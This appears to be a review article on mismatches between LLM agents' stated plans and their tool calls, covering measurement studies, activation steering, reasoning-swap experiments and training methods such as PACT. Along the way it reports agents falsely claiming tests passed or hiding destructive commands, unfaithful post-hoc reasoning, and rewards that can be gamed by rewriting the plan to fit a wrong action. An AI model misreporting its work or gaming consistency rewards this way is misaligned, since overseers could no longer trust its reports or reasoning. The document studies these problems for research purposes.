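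In one of Dong and colleagues' examples of a reasoning gap, the user wanted news podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, but it pressed the phone's system back key, which was the reference action. Strictly, the action did not match the stated plan, but few users would care about the difference.

### When the agent states its decision explicitly

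Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, avoided the interpretation problem by having poker agents write their decision in a fixed form. After reasoning about a Texas Hold'em hand, the agents wrote a line with one of four words (fold, check, call or raise) and then their move in JSON. Wang compared the word with the move. Wang also tried a cruder method, using a program that searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision.

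| Model | Mismatch, decision from prose | Mismatch, decision from the fixed line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 1.4% |

The search program caused almost all of the apparent disconnect. It often picked a move that the player had discussed and then rejected, and it found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's answers. DeepSeek-Reasoner keeps its reasoning in a separate field, so its responses contained almost no prose to search, and only 62% of them included the fixed line.

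The phone study's evaluator is a trained model, so this result doesn't mean that the phone figures are ten times too high, and Wang doesn't claim that about other studies. Poker with a fixed line is also a very easy test, because the agent only has to repeat a word it just wrote, chosen from four options. The line contains no bet size, so an agent that planned a small raise and made a huge one would pass.

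The poker study also shows that "the action the reasoning implies" can mean either the action the agent says it will take or the action that follows from its numbers and rules. In one hand, Haiku estimated its share of the pot at 42% and the share it needed to justify calling at 16.7%. It correctly restated the rule it had been given, which required a raise with these numbers, but then announced a call and called. The action matched the stated plan, so there was no disconnect. Haiku's error was its earlier conclusion that it should call. An evaluator that relied on the numbers and the rule would nevertheless expect a raise, see a call, and report an execution gap.

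Such slips made up 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify and 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Of Haiku's slips, 99.5% were towards the more cautious move. Some of the execution gaps in other studies may be slips of this kind. Comparing the call with the announced next step would not catch them.

### Coding agents and other tool users

The most direct figures on how often coding agents' actions depart from their stated plans come from hand-labelled runs. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) took 40 runs from each of three bug-fixing agents and labelled whether each action followed from the thought before it. The mismatch rates were 1.4% of steps for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover. AutoCodeRover's runs averaged only six steps, so its rate represents roughly nine mismatches.

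These rates are far below the phone agents', but the two kinds of study measure mismatches differently. A person judging whether a search follows logically from a thought will accept many searches, whereas the phone evaluator picks one action and compares its parameters. Phone agents also have to convert their plan into coordinates, which can introduce further errors.

Mismatches were more common in runs that failed. For OpenHands, 3.5% of steps in failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with 1.0% in successful runs. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 4.8% and zero. For RepairAgent, 12 of the 30 failed runs contained a mismatch, compared with one of the ten successful runs, partly because the failed runs were almost twice as long and had more opportunities for one. The difference per step was only 1.4% in RepairAgent's failed runs against 0.8% in its successful ones.

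A single mismatch can still waste many steps. In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and planned to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the confusion that followed kept the agent working until step 38. RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the rates may not hold for current coding agents.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) reports a higher figure, 13.2%, for "reasoning–action mismatch", one of the 14 types into which it sorts the failures of multi-agent systems. The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so 13.2% is a share of failures, not a rate per step. In a system that rarely fails, these mismatches could affect very few actions. The category also covers more than tool calls, and the paper's example is a message from one agent to another.

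Several studies from 2026 cover newer models but measure something slightly different. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) splits an agent into a planner, which sets sub-goals, and an actor, which operates the screen. The two disagreed about the state of the screen at a rate of 26.5% when Opus-5 filled both roles and 41.6% when GPT-5.6-sol did. With structured text in place of screenshots, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%. The actor can still follow the plan despite such disagreements. Of the cases in which it followed the planner's sub-goals completely, 82.9% contained at least one.

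*DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether tool-calling agents ask permission. Models first judged whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action or check with the user. When they then faced the same scenario as a task, with tools and the option of asking a question, they asked far less often than they had judged an agent should. Each model was still more likely to call the proposed tool in scenarios where it had tended to approve the action, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. However, the judgement and the action came from separate prompts, and the second did not show the proposed action or mention permission. The results therefore show that models act inconsistently with their earlier judgements, but they don't show an agent announcing one step and then taking another.

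Coding agents also describe their actions afterwards. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares an agent's final message with its command log to find runs where the agent claims that the tests pass without having run any, or does not mention a destructive command it ran. The log makes these reports easy to check. A report can be false even if every call in the run matched its plan.

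## Whether the stated plan causes the action

If an agent writes that it will refund the card and then sends `voucher`, the obvious diagnosis is that it planned correctly and slipped while writing the call. The label "plan–action disconnect" doesn't require that diagnosis, because it only compares a sentence with a call. Calling the mismatch an execution error is a claim about causes, and it needs three premises:

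1. The text states the agent's plan.
2. The agent formed the plan before it settled on the action.
3. The action depends on the plan, so a different plan would have led to a different call.

If an agent's stated plan wasn't its actual plan, or was written after the model chose the action, it may be a justification for something the model was going to do anyway. If the action doesn't depend on the stated plan, a mismatch between them isn't a failure to carry out a plan. Rewarding consistency may then not fix the action, because the agent can get the reward as easily by changing the text as by changing the tool call.

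### Why agreement proves little

An agent's stated reasoning usually matches its call, but this does not show that the reasoning caused the call. *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a system in which the two always match because the text is chosen to fit the call. The system was entered in an Arabic function-calling competition, one track of which asked for reasoning as well as a call. The model writes reasoning and a call. A program then validates the call, discards the reasoning, and inserts a fixed Arabic sentence for the chosen function.

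The track's score is 0.3 × function accuracy + 0.5 × exact match of the arguments + 0.2 × ThinkRate, where ThinkRate is the share of outputs that contain reasoning. The system gets a perfect ThinkRate by construction, and Khairallah and Zubiaga write that the track's scores measure "trace presence, not faithfulness". The arguments were wrong in 54 of the 500 development examples that needed a call, but comparing the inserted sentences with the chosen functions would have shown no disconnect in any of them.

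Models can also produce a matching justification themselves. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The researchers averaged the activations recorded just before the reasoning began, separately for cases where the model went on to call a tool and cases where it didn't. The difference between the two averages was their "steering vector", which they added to push the model towards a call or subtracted to push it away.

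In one case the user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it reasoned that since `set_volume` was the available function, the correct action must be to set the volume to 100, and made that call. The reasoning matches the call, but the steering caused the change in both.

On the When2Call benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call changed its decision in 62 of 100 cases. Two model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of these, and in 53 they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

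### When the choice forms

Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the choice to call a tool comes before the written reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 90% in all four combinations of model and benchmark. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random case with a call above a random case without one.) The probe's prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

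This is weaker evidence of an early decision than it sounds. When a request plainly fits one of the tools, the call is easy to predict from the request alone, so the probe may be detecting how obvious the case is. The steering experiment does show that the vector affects the outcome. At the strongest setting, the vector changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. But the researchers kept applying the vector while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before the reasoning was enough to determine the decision.

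A model can decide to call a tool without writing a plan. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, so any tool call began with the first token. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which only the first request led to a tool call. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two requests across these pairs to get a tool-call vector.

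Adding the vector produced a call on all 200 held-out "discuss" requests, and subtracting it prevented one on all 200 "write" requests. In long customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, adding the same vector turned 70.0% of text replies into calls and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%. All seven models tested had similar vectors. The experiment didn't examine which tool the model picks or what arguments it writes. Because no written plan opposed the vector, it also can't show which of the two would determine whether the model makes a call.

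Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked how an agent's choice of action changed as it reasoned. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to move around a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers cut off its reasoning at many points, forced it to choose one of the four directions, and recorded the probability of each. The preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

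In 753 decisions, the agent explicitly committed to a direction in its text. The forced choice had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Taken literally, the second premise is usually false here, because the agent's choice was already stable when it announced its plan. But the earlier reasoning may still have produced the choice, since each forced choice depends on the text written so far.

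The timing of the decision also varies between systems. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that can decline to act, probed activations at four points in the reasoning and found that the decision formed late. It warns against relying on probes at the end of the reasoning, because the activations may by then contain information copied from the explanation.

### Exchanging the reasoning

The most direct test of the third premise is to change the text and see whether the action changes. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) did this with agents that manage a few files. The agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. Background events toggle the locks. The agent is told which file changed but not whether it is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history.

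For the exchange, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They used 114 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 104 for Qwen3.5-9B. The steps were:

1. Let the model write its reasoning for each history.
2. Put the reasoning for the unlocked version into the locked history, and the other way round.
3. Let the model write the next command.

Neither model ever moved the locked file when given its own reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41, compared with 45 and 41 when the file really was unlocked. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision to move the file in two pairs at most. The models followed the reasoning even though the correct information was still in the prompt.

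The models did not follow every part of the reasoning, though. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair. The models seem to have acted on the conclusion about what to do next, not on the facts meant to support it. An evaluator that infers the plan from those facts can therefore raise a false alarm, as in Wang's poker study.

A further test on 400 saved histories per model checked whether extra text of any kind would help. The table shows how often attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, depending on what came before the command.

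| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning written for another history | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| An accurate table of locks and locations | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Each cell covers only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large. The model still committed many violations when given a correct table of the locks, so its reasoning must do more than supply facts.

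In a second set of pairs, one of the locks had switched since the start. Qwen3-8B again followed the exchanged reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The exchange had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, partly because that model seldom moved the file even when it was unlocked (12 of 303 pairs). The evidence is also limited because both models come from one developer and the researchers tested single decisions in a very small environment.

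Okcu and colleagues got a similar result in the grid. They gave the agent one situation together with the start of its reasoning about another, in which it had moved in a different direction. Over 396 such pairs, the agent gave the direction from the other situation an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning off. It gave 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen in the situation it was shown.

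They also added one sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent always switched when the action it would otherwise have taken had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. The text clearly influences the choice, but an agent with a strong preference sometimes keeps its original action.

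Steering activations was much less effective here than in the experiments on whether to call a tool. Pushing the agent towards a particular direction succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random vector. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision redirected the agent in 20.8% of cases. A yes-or-no choice may be easier to steer than a choice among several actions, but Okcu and colleagues tested only some of the possible edits.

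Studies of robot models conflict. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced only the written reasoning of a model that turns images and instructions into movement decisions, and the decisions followed the new text. Plausible but wrong reasoning had nearly the same effect as fixed reasoning, which suggests that the model wasn't just copying words like "right". *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found that reasoning had almost no such control over actions in DeepThinkVLA, a robot model trained specifically to make its actions depend more on its reasoning. Changing "grasp" to "release" in the reasoning altered how closely the gripper approached the object by 0.1 mm, and changed the actions less than gibberish did.

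Training can also deliberately weaken the link between plan and action. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested models on 400 choices between two actions in the household game ALFWorld, each preceded by a plausible argument for the wrong action. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases, and the model trained to judge actions did so in 28.25%. The trained model chose correctly in 50.75% of cases, compared with 2.25% for the original. Its correct choices contradicted the preceding argument, so a consistency check would have counted them as disconnects.

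Even when the text steers the action, it may not determine the exact call. In the resampling experiment in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, only about 30% of the reasoning passages led to calls that all had the same meaning. The passages came from failed runs, which may contain vaguer reasoning than successful ones. Sampling began after the model had started a tool call, so the experiment measured variation in what the model called, not in whether it called a tool.

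### The knowing–doing gap

Researchers call it a "knowing–doing gap" when a model has the right information but doesn't act on it. Whether this is the same as a plan–action disconnect depends on what counts as knowing.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B play a game with several buttons that give different average rewards. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. UCB, a standard algorithm, does this by scoring each button on its average reward plus a bonus for being tried less often. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose a button.

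The model was counted as knowing the right button if its calculation ranked that button highest, which happened 87% of the time. Yet after correct calculations, it usually picked the best button among those it had already tried (58%), and less often the one with the highest score (21%). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%. The model is old and fairly small by current standards. More importantly for disconnects, the scoring compares the calculation with the button pressed and ignores any statement in between of which button the model will choose, so the model may have announced the wrong button and then pressed it.

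In Wang's poker experiment, which separates these two steps, almost all the errors occurred between the reasoning and the announced decision. When Wang told Claude Haiku 4.5 to apply its rule mechanically, without commenting on how weak its hand looked, it misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. The model could therefore do the comparison in many of the cases where it had ignored the result.

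Other studies look inside the network for the knowledge. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, first had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. If a model failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model and question. When they offered the tools, the models' decisions about whether to call one didn't match this need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Some of these mismatches were unneeded calls, including most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches in arithmetic.

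A probe could often predict from the activations whether the model needed a tool, and in most mismatches the probe was right and the action wrong. When Cheng and colleagues used the probe to decide whether to call the tool, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.58% to 9.42%. Since the probe's output now determined every call, 9.42% is the probe's own error rate. The result shows that the activations contain useful information about the model's limits, but not that the model had concluded it needed a tool and then failed to call one. The comparison also didn't involve a stated plan.

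The belief–action gap of Okcu and colleagues also infers what the agent knows. They use probes to estimate where the agent takes itself to be, and they fit a model to its past moves to estimate how much it values each position. The gap *R* is the value the agent gives up by its choice:

```
R = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)
```

Suppose the probes assign a probability of 0.8 to the agent being in cell X and 0.2 to it being in cell Y. Going up is worth 1 in X and 0 in Y, and going left is worth the reverse. The expected value is 0.8 for going up and 0.2 for going left, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.6 between the better action and the one it took. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning.

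Reasoning seems to bring actions closer to what the agent knows, but the estimate is shaky. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap between the agent's actions and its knowledge must therefore come from errors in estimating its values. Three cases give more direct evidence. In each, the agent walked into a wall but correctly reported, in response to a separate prompt, that the way was blocked. Because the prompts were separate, these answers weren't plans either.

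*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) also found that reasoning helped. On tasks that always needed a tool, it compared the share of cases where the model judged the need correctly but acted wrongly with the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The first share exceeded the second by 42.58 points for a version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning and by 1.96 points for the version with it. As with the difference between GTA and EM, the result can be near zero even when both kinds of mismatch are common, because they cancel out.

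Poor results alone don't show that an agent failed to act on what it knew, because it may never have known what to do. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage stock, therefore compares each agent with a reference player that has no information the agent lacks. If the reference player could see the true demand, the comparison couldn't distinguish failing to recognise a change in demand from failing to act on it.

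### What a mismatch can mean

An execution slip is only one of several possible explanations for why the agent announces a card refund but sends `voucher`. The experiments differ in which explanations they leave open.

| Experiment | What a mismatch could still be |
|---|---|
| Exchanged reasoning (Mouseli and Moayedi) | A slip, because the action normally follows the conclusion in the text. It could also be a false alarm, if the evaluator inferred the plan from the facts. |
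| Borrowed reasoning and added sentences (Okcu and colleagues) | A slip, or an earlier preference too strong for the announcement to overturn |
| Repeated calls after the same reasoning (*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*) | One of several calls that the text allowed, if the plan was vague. "Refund the card" is not vague. |
| Steering before and during reasoning (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | An early tendency that prevailed over the text, at least for missing or unannounced calls |
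| Tool-call vector without reasoning (Gong and colleagues) | A call that the prompt triggered without any help from a plan |
| Edited robot reasoning (*When Reasoning Helps Action*) | Text that had little control over the action in the first place |
| Correct calculation, wrong button (Schmied and colleagues) | A wrong conclusion that the agent then carried out faithfully |

With an open-weight model, an investigator can narrow down the possible causes of a single mismatch. The investigator first keeps the reasoning fixed and samples the call many times. If nearly every sample contains `card`, the `voucher` was an unlucky draw. If many contain `voucher`, the investigator can change the refund method announced in the reasoning and sample again. If the calls stay the same, the announcement had little influence on that field. Neither check works when the provider hides the reasoning.

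## Training agents to carry out their own plans

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. The score usually covers the whole response, so when an agent plans correctly but makes the wrong tool call, the low score counts against the plan as well as the call. Deciding which parts of a response deserve credit or blame is called "credit assignment".

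### One score for the plan and the action

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common way to train agents. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response gets a reward *r*, and the method compares that reward with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

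Suppose the travel company's agent writes four responses to the customer who wants a refund to their card. Two of the calls use `card` and two use `voucher`. The reward is 1 for `card` and 0 for `voucher`, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Response | Stated plan | Call | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | card | `card` | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | card | `voucher` | 0 | −1 |
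| 3 | voucher | `voucher` | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | voucher | `card` | 1 | +1 |

The correct plan in response 2 gets −1, the same as the wrong call after it, and the wrong plan in response 4 gets +1. Across the group, the `card` calls total +2 and the `voucher` calls total −2, so the agent learns the right call. Each plan totals zero, so the agent doesn't learn which plan is better.

Real groups are rarely this evenly balanced. If correct plans lead to correct calls more often than wrong plans do, they still earn more reward on average, and execution gaps only weaken the training signal. How much they weaken it depends on how common they are. Dong and colleagues report them in 2% to 22% of steps in phone agents.

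### Rewarding agreement

One remedy is to pay the agent for doing what it said it would do. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, did this with Faithful-Agent, a phone agent built on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Its reward is:

```
r = 0.85 × action match + 0.15 × consistency
```

The action match compares the agent's action with the reference action and gives partial credit for near misses. The consistency score comes from keyword rules. It is high if the reasoning contains the word "type" and the agent types, and low if the agent taps instead. Vague reasoning gets a middling score.

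The case for this reward is strongest when an agent reasons that it should stop but taps anyway. Hu and colleagues tested for this with "trap" steps, altering the screen or the instruction so that the agent should back out. Adding the consistency reward to plain GRPO cut contradictions between thought and action from 26.67% to 16.31% of responses. It also raised success on trap steps from 76.81% to 78.29%, but success on ordinary steps fell from 66.14% to 64.36%. The drop in contradictions is partly to be expected, because the same keyword rules were used to set the reward and to measure contradictions.

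The main objection, raised in *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is that an agent can also earn this reward by changing its plan to fit a wrong action. With Faithful-Agent's weights, and consistency scores of 1 for agreement and 0 for contradiction, the four travel responses would earn 1, 0, 0.15 and 0.85. Response 3 now scores higher than response 2, although both issue a voucher and only response 2 had the right plan. An agent that keeps sending `voucher` can gain 0.15 by first saying it will issue a voucher.

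Hu and colleagues also trained an agent on the consistency reward alone. Success on trap steps stayed high at 77.40%, but success on ordinary steps fell to 5.66%. The correct action on a trap step is a system button such as Back or Home, so the agent probably learned to announce and press one on almost every step. The action match, weighted at 0.15, limits this behavior.

### How PACT separates the plan from the action

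PACT, which stands for Plan-Action Consistency Training, adds no reward for agreement. It uses the reference action to find responses where the plan was right and only the action needs correcting. This takes three yes-or-no judgments:

- Is the plan correct for the task?
- Is the action valid for the task and the current state?
- Does the action carry out the plan?

PACT intervenes only when the plan is right, the action is wrong, and the two do not agree. If the plan is wrong but the action is right, making the action follow the plan would do harm, so PACT leaves ordinary GRPO unchanged. It does the same when both are wrong, even if they agree.

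During training, a program makes these judgments by fixed rules. For phone agents it works as follows:

1. Search the last four sentences of the reasoning, from the end backwards, for one immediate action. Reject negated plans, plans with several steps and conflicting action types.
2. Check that the plan is specific enough. A tap needs explicit coordinates, a scroll needs one direction, and typing or launching an app needs one quoted text.
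3. Compare the plan with the reference action. A planned tap must be within 7% of the screen's shorter side from the reference point.
4. Confirm that the emitted action falls short of full credit against the reference.
5. Confirm that the emitted action departs from the plan, either in its type, direction or text, or by more than one unit on a coordinate grid that runs from 0 to 999.

For a response that passes all five steps, PACT changes the advantage of the tokens that state the plan:

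```
plan tokens:       max(advantage, 0)
all other tokens:  advantage, unchanged
```

If response 2 qualified, its plan would go from −1 to 0 while its call stayed at −1, raising the card plan's total across the group from 0 to +1. This protection is incomplete because training on the other tokens changes the same network and can make the plan less likely.

Protecting the plan doesn't teach the agent the right action, so PACT adds a second step. It copies the response, keeps the reasoning word for word and replaces the wrong action with the reference action. Let *s*⁺ be the log-probability that the model gives the reference action after that reasoning, and *s*⁻ the log-probability of the wrong action. Training then reduces this loss, summed over all such pairs:

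```
loss   = Σ w × (s⁻ − s⁺)
w      = (λβ / B) × σ(β × [gap now − gap at start])
gap    = s⁻ − s⁺
```

*B* is the number of responses in the batch (128 for the phone agent), λ and β are both 0.1, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. "Now" means just before the current update, and "at start" refers to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The weight *w* stays fixed during the update. If the gap hasn't changed since the start, σ is 0.5. When the gap has moved 10 units in favour of the correct action, σ falls to 0.27, so pairs that the model has largely learned count for less.

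Only the action's tokens count toward *s*⁺ and *s*⁻, so this loss does not reward rewriting the plan. The extra computation lengthened training on phone tasks by about 2%, and the trained agent runs as before.

### Results from four training configurations

Cai and colleagues trained four versions each of a phone agent and a desktop agent. The phone versions all started from Qwen3.5-9B and used the same 10,000 examples. For both agents, the first version used plain GRPO. The second added action repair for any wrong action, regardless of the plan. The third limited repair to responses that passed the selection rules, and the fourth, full PACT, also protected the plan.

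The task success figures come from AndroidWorld (116 interactive phone tasks) and OSWorld (369 desktop tasks). The plan–action consistency figures come from recorded AndroidControl steps in two settings. In High, the agent gets only the overall goal, and in Low it also gets an instruction for the current step. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AndroidWorld success | OSWorld success | Consistency, High | Consistency, Low |
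|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 60.34 | 40.92 | 83.71 | 86.39 |
| Repair of any wrong action | 61.21 | 41.19 | 80.04 | 78.47 |
| Selected repair | 62.93 | 42.55 | 86.43 | 88.14 |
| PACT | 68.97 | 44.17 | 89.74 | 87.56 |

Unselective repair made the agents less consistent, probably because it also trains them to output the reference action when their reasoning calls for a different one. This can turn a step where both the plan and the action are wrong into a reasoning gap, where the action is right but the plan is still wrong.

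The methods rank the same by task success on phones and desktops, which supports PACT, but the differences are uncertain. PACT completed 80 AndroidWorld tasks, and plain GRPO completed 70. Treating the two results as independent samples gives the 8.63-point difference a standard error of about 6 points. On OSWorld, the difference is 12 tasks, which is less than one standard error. Cai and colleagues report one result per configuration, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

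The consistency gain also depends on which responses are included. The evaluator excludes responses from which it can't extract an intended action. In the High setting, it judged 8,218 of plain GRPO's 8,444 responses but only 7,852 of PACT's. As a share of all 8,444 steps, consistent actions rose from 81.5% with plain GRPO to 83.4% with PACT, a gain of about 2 points, compared with 6 among judged responses. In the Low setting, PACT produced 27 fewer consistent actions than plain GRPO.

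### Testing the repair and the protection separately

To test the repair, the researchers took 23 steps where the plain GRPO agent had stated a valid plan but launched an app instead. They gave every model the same screenshot and that agent's exact reasoning, and had it write only the action. Selected repair and PACT both got all 23 right, and unselective repair got 22. Plain GRPO got 13 right when it tried again, which is a fairer baseline than zero because the researchers had chosen only steps it had failed. Plan protection made no difference here, as expected with a fixed plan.

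Protection mattered more when the models also wrote their own reasoning. On 30 other steps with natural execution gaps, PACT produced a correct plan and a valid action that matched it in 19 cases, compared with 13 for selected repair. Both models acted consistently with their plans in 24 of the 30 cases, but PACT's plan was correct in 18 of these and the other model's in 13. In one case, a pop-up covered the search field of a shopping app. PACT closed the pop-up, while the other model followed its incorrect plan to type into the covered field. These samples are small, and the researchers assigned the final labels themselves.

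In a larger comparison, PACT retained 89.51% of the High steps that plain GRPO got right, and selected repair retained 86.34%. In the Low setting, the figures were 92.37% and 89.07%. But PACT's overall accuracy on single steps barely differed from plain GRPO's. On High steps, it corrected 631 of plain GRPO's errors and introduced 553 new ones, a net gain of 78 correct steps. In the Low setting, it had a net loss of 26. Cai and colleagues argue that retained skills matter especially in long tasks, where each action affects the next. That helps explain why PACT beats unprotected repair, but not why it completes more tasks than plain GRPO.

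PACT also needs an annotated reference action for every training step, and it can reject a good plan when the annotator chose a different valid action. A plan to "tap the search icon" doesn't qualify unless it includes coordinates. The evidence comes from screen-operating agents built on one model with about 9 billion parameters, and the tests of individual steps cover only phones.

### Equivalents for agents that call APIs

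Agents that call software through schemas have the same problem. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Qwen3-8B lacked the phone number it needed to set up two-factor authentication. The model decided at the end of its reasoning to ask the user, but then called the tool with the invented number `+1234567890`. When a required value was missing, the model noted this in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked for the value in only 65%.

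StateAlign can give different parts of one response different credit. When a number the agent needs is missing, it pairs the situation with a version in which the number is available, and describes the appropriate next steps for each. A frozen copy of the base model then scores each token the agent wrote by how much more likely it is in the real situation than in the paired one. A decision to ask the user can so gain credit while an invented number in the same response loses it. On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool calls, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 55.2%. Training on the same data with outcome rewards alone reached 53.0%, so the token scores account for only 2.2 points of the 9.7-point gain.

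*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning according to how well it helps a small "student" model, which reads the reasoning and tries to make the call. If the student succeeds in four of five attempts and its usual rate is two in five, the reasoning earns 0.4. Removing this reward lowered BFCL accuracy from 72.21% to 68.35% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 72.14% to 71.84% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method adds the reward to the score for the call before computing a single advantage, so a wrong call can still lower the credit given to the reasoning that preceded it. The method also needs correct reference calls, and the main tests cover only single-turn requests.

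*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* describes the closest equivalent to PACT that needs no reference calls. When every tool-using attempt at a question fails, the method can keep the reasoning from one attempt, sample several new calls after it, and continue each run to an answer. If any answer is correct, the original reasoning gets a reward of 1 instead of 0, while the new calls are compared only with each other. At 8 billion parameters, this improved average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.8 points over GRPO. But one success shows only that the reasoning could lead to a correct answer. The plan may have been vague, or the agent may have recovered from a bad plan later in the run.

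Training can also penalize a correct call for a mistake the agent makes afterwards. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, give an example in which an agent looks up the right order and refund policy but then misstates the policy to the customer. Their method scores the final reply separately, so the mistake no longer counts against the calls, but the reasoning and the calls still share one advantage. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) adjusts the advantages of all tool-call tokens for a prompt. If their average is negative, it raises them all by the same amount to bring the average to zero. This protects tool use in general, but it doesn't check whether any particular call was correct or followed the agent's plan.

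## Malformed actions and where they come from

The call that should cancel booking B-204 and refund the card can fail at each stage of the software's checks, in this order:

| Kind | What the model writes | Error message |
|---|---|---|
| No recognisable call | The right call, but as ordinary text in the reply | none |
| Broken JSON | The arguments without the closing brace | `Expecting ',' delimiter` |
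| Unknown tool | `cancelBooking` | `Unknown tool: cancelBooking` |
| Missing parameter | No `refund_to` | `'refund_to' is a required property` |
| Undeclared parameter | An extra field, `"reason": "illness"` | `Additional properties are not allowed ('reason' was unexpected)` |
| Wrong type | `"booking_id": 204` | `204 is not of type 'string'` |
| Value outside the permitted list | `"refund_to": "credit card"` | `'credit card' is not one of ['card', 'voucher']` |

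The parser and schema messages come from two common Python libraries, and their wording differs in other software. Some models write calls in tags instead of pure JSON, and an unclosed tag has the same effect as a missing brace.

The first kind is the easiest to miss because the program treats it as an ordinary reply to the user. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, describes an agent that read its tool call aloud to the caller as "call colon finish underscore conversation". Software can also recognise a failed attempt and report it. In *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on the hosting company Groq's forum, a customer posts a call with a doubled opening marker, the stray Spanish word "función" and an apparently stuttered tool name, `check_check_availability`. Groq replied that its parser now checks more thoroughly for such attempts and returns an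 error so that the customer's program can try again.

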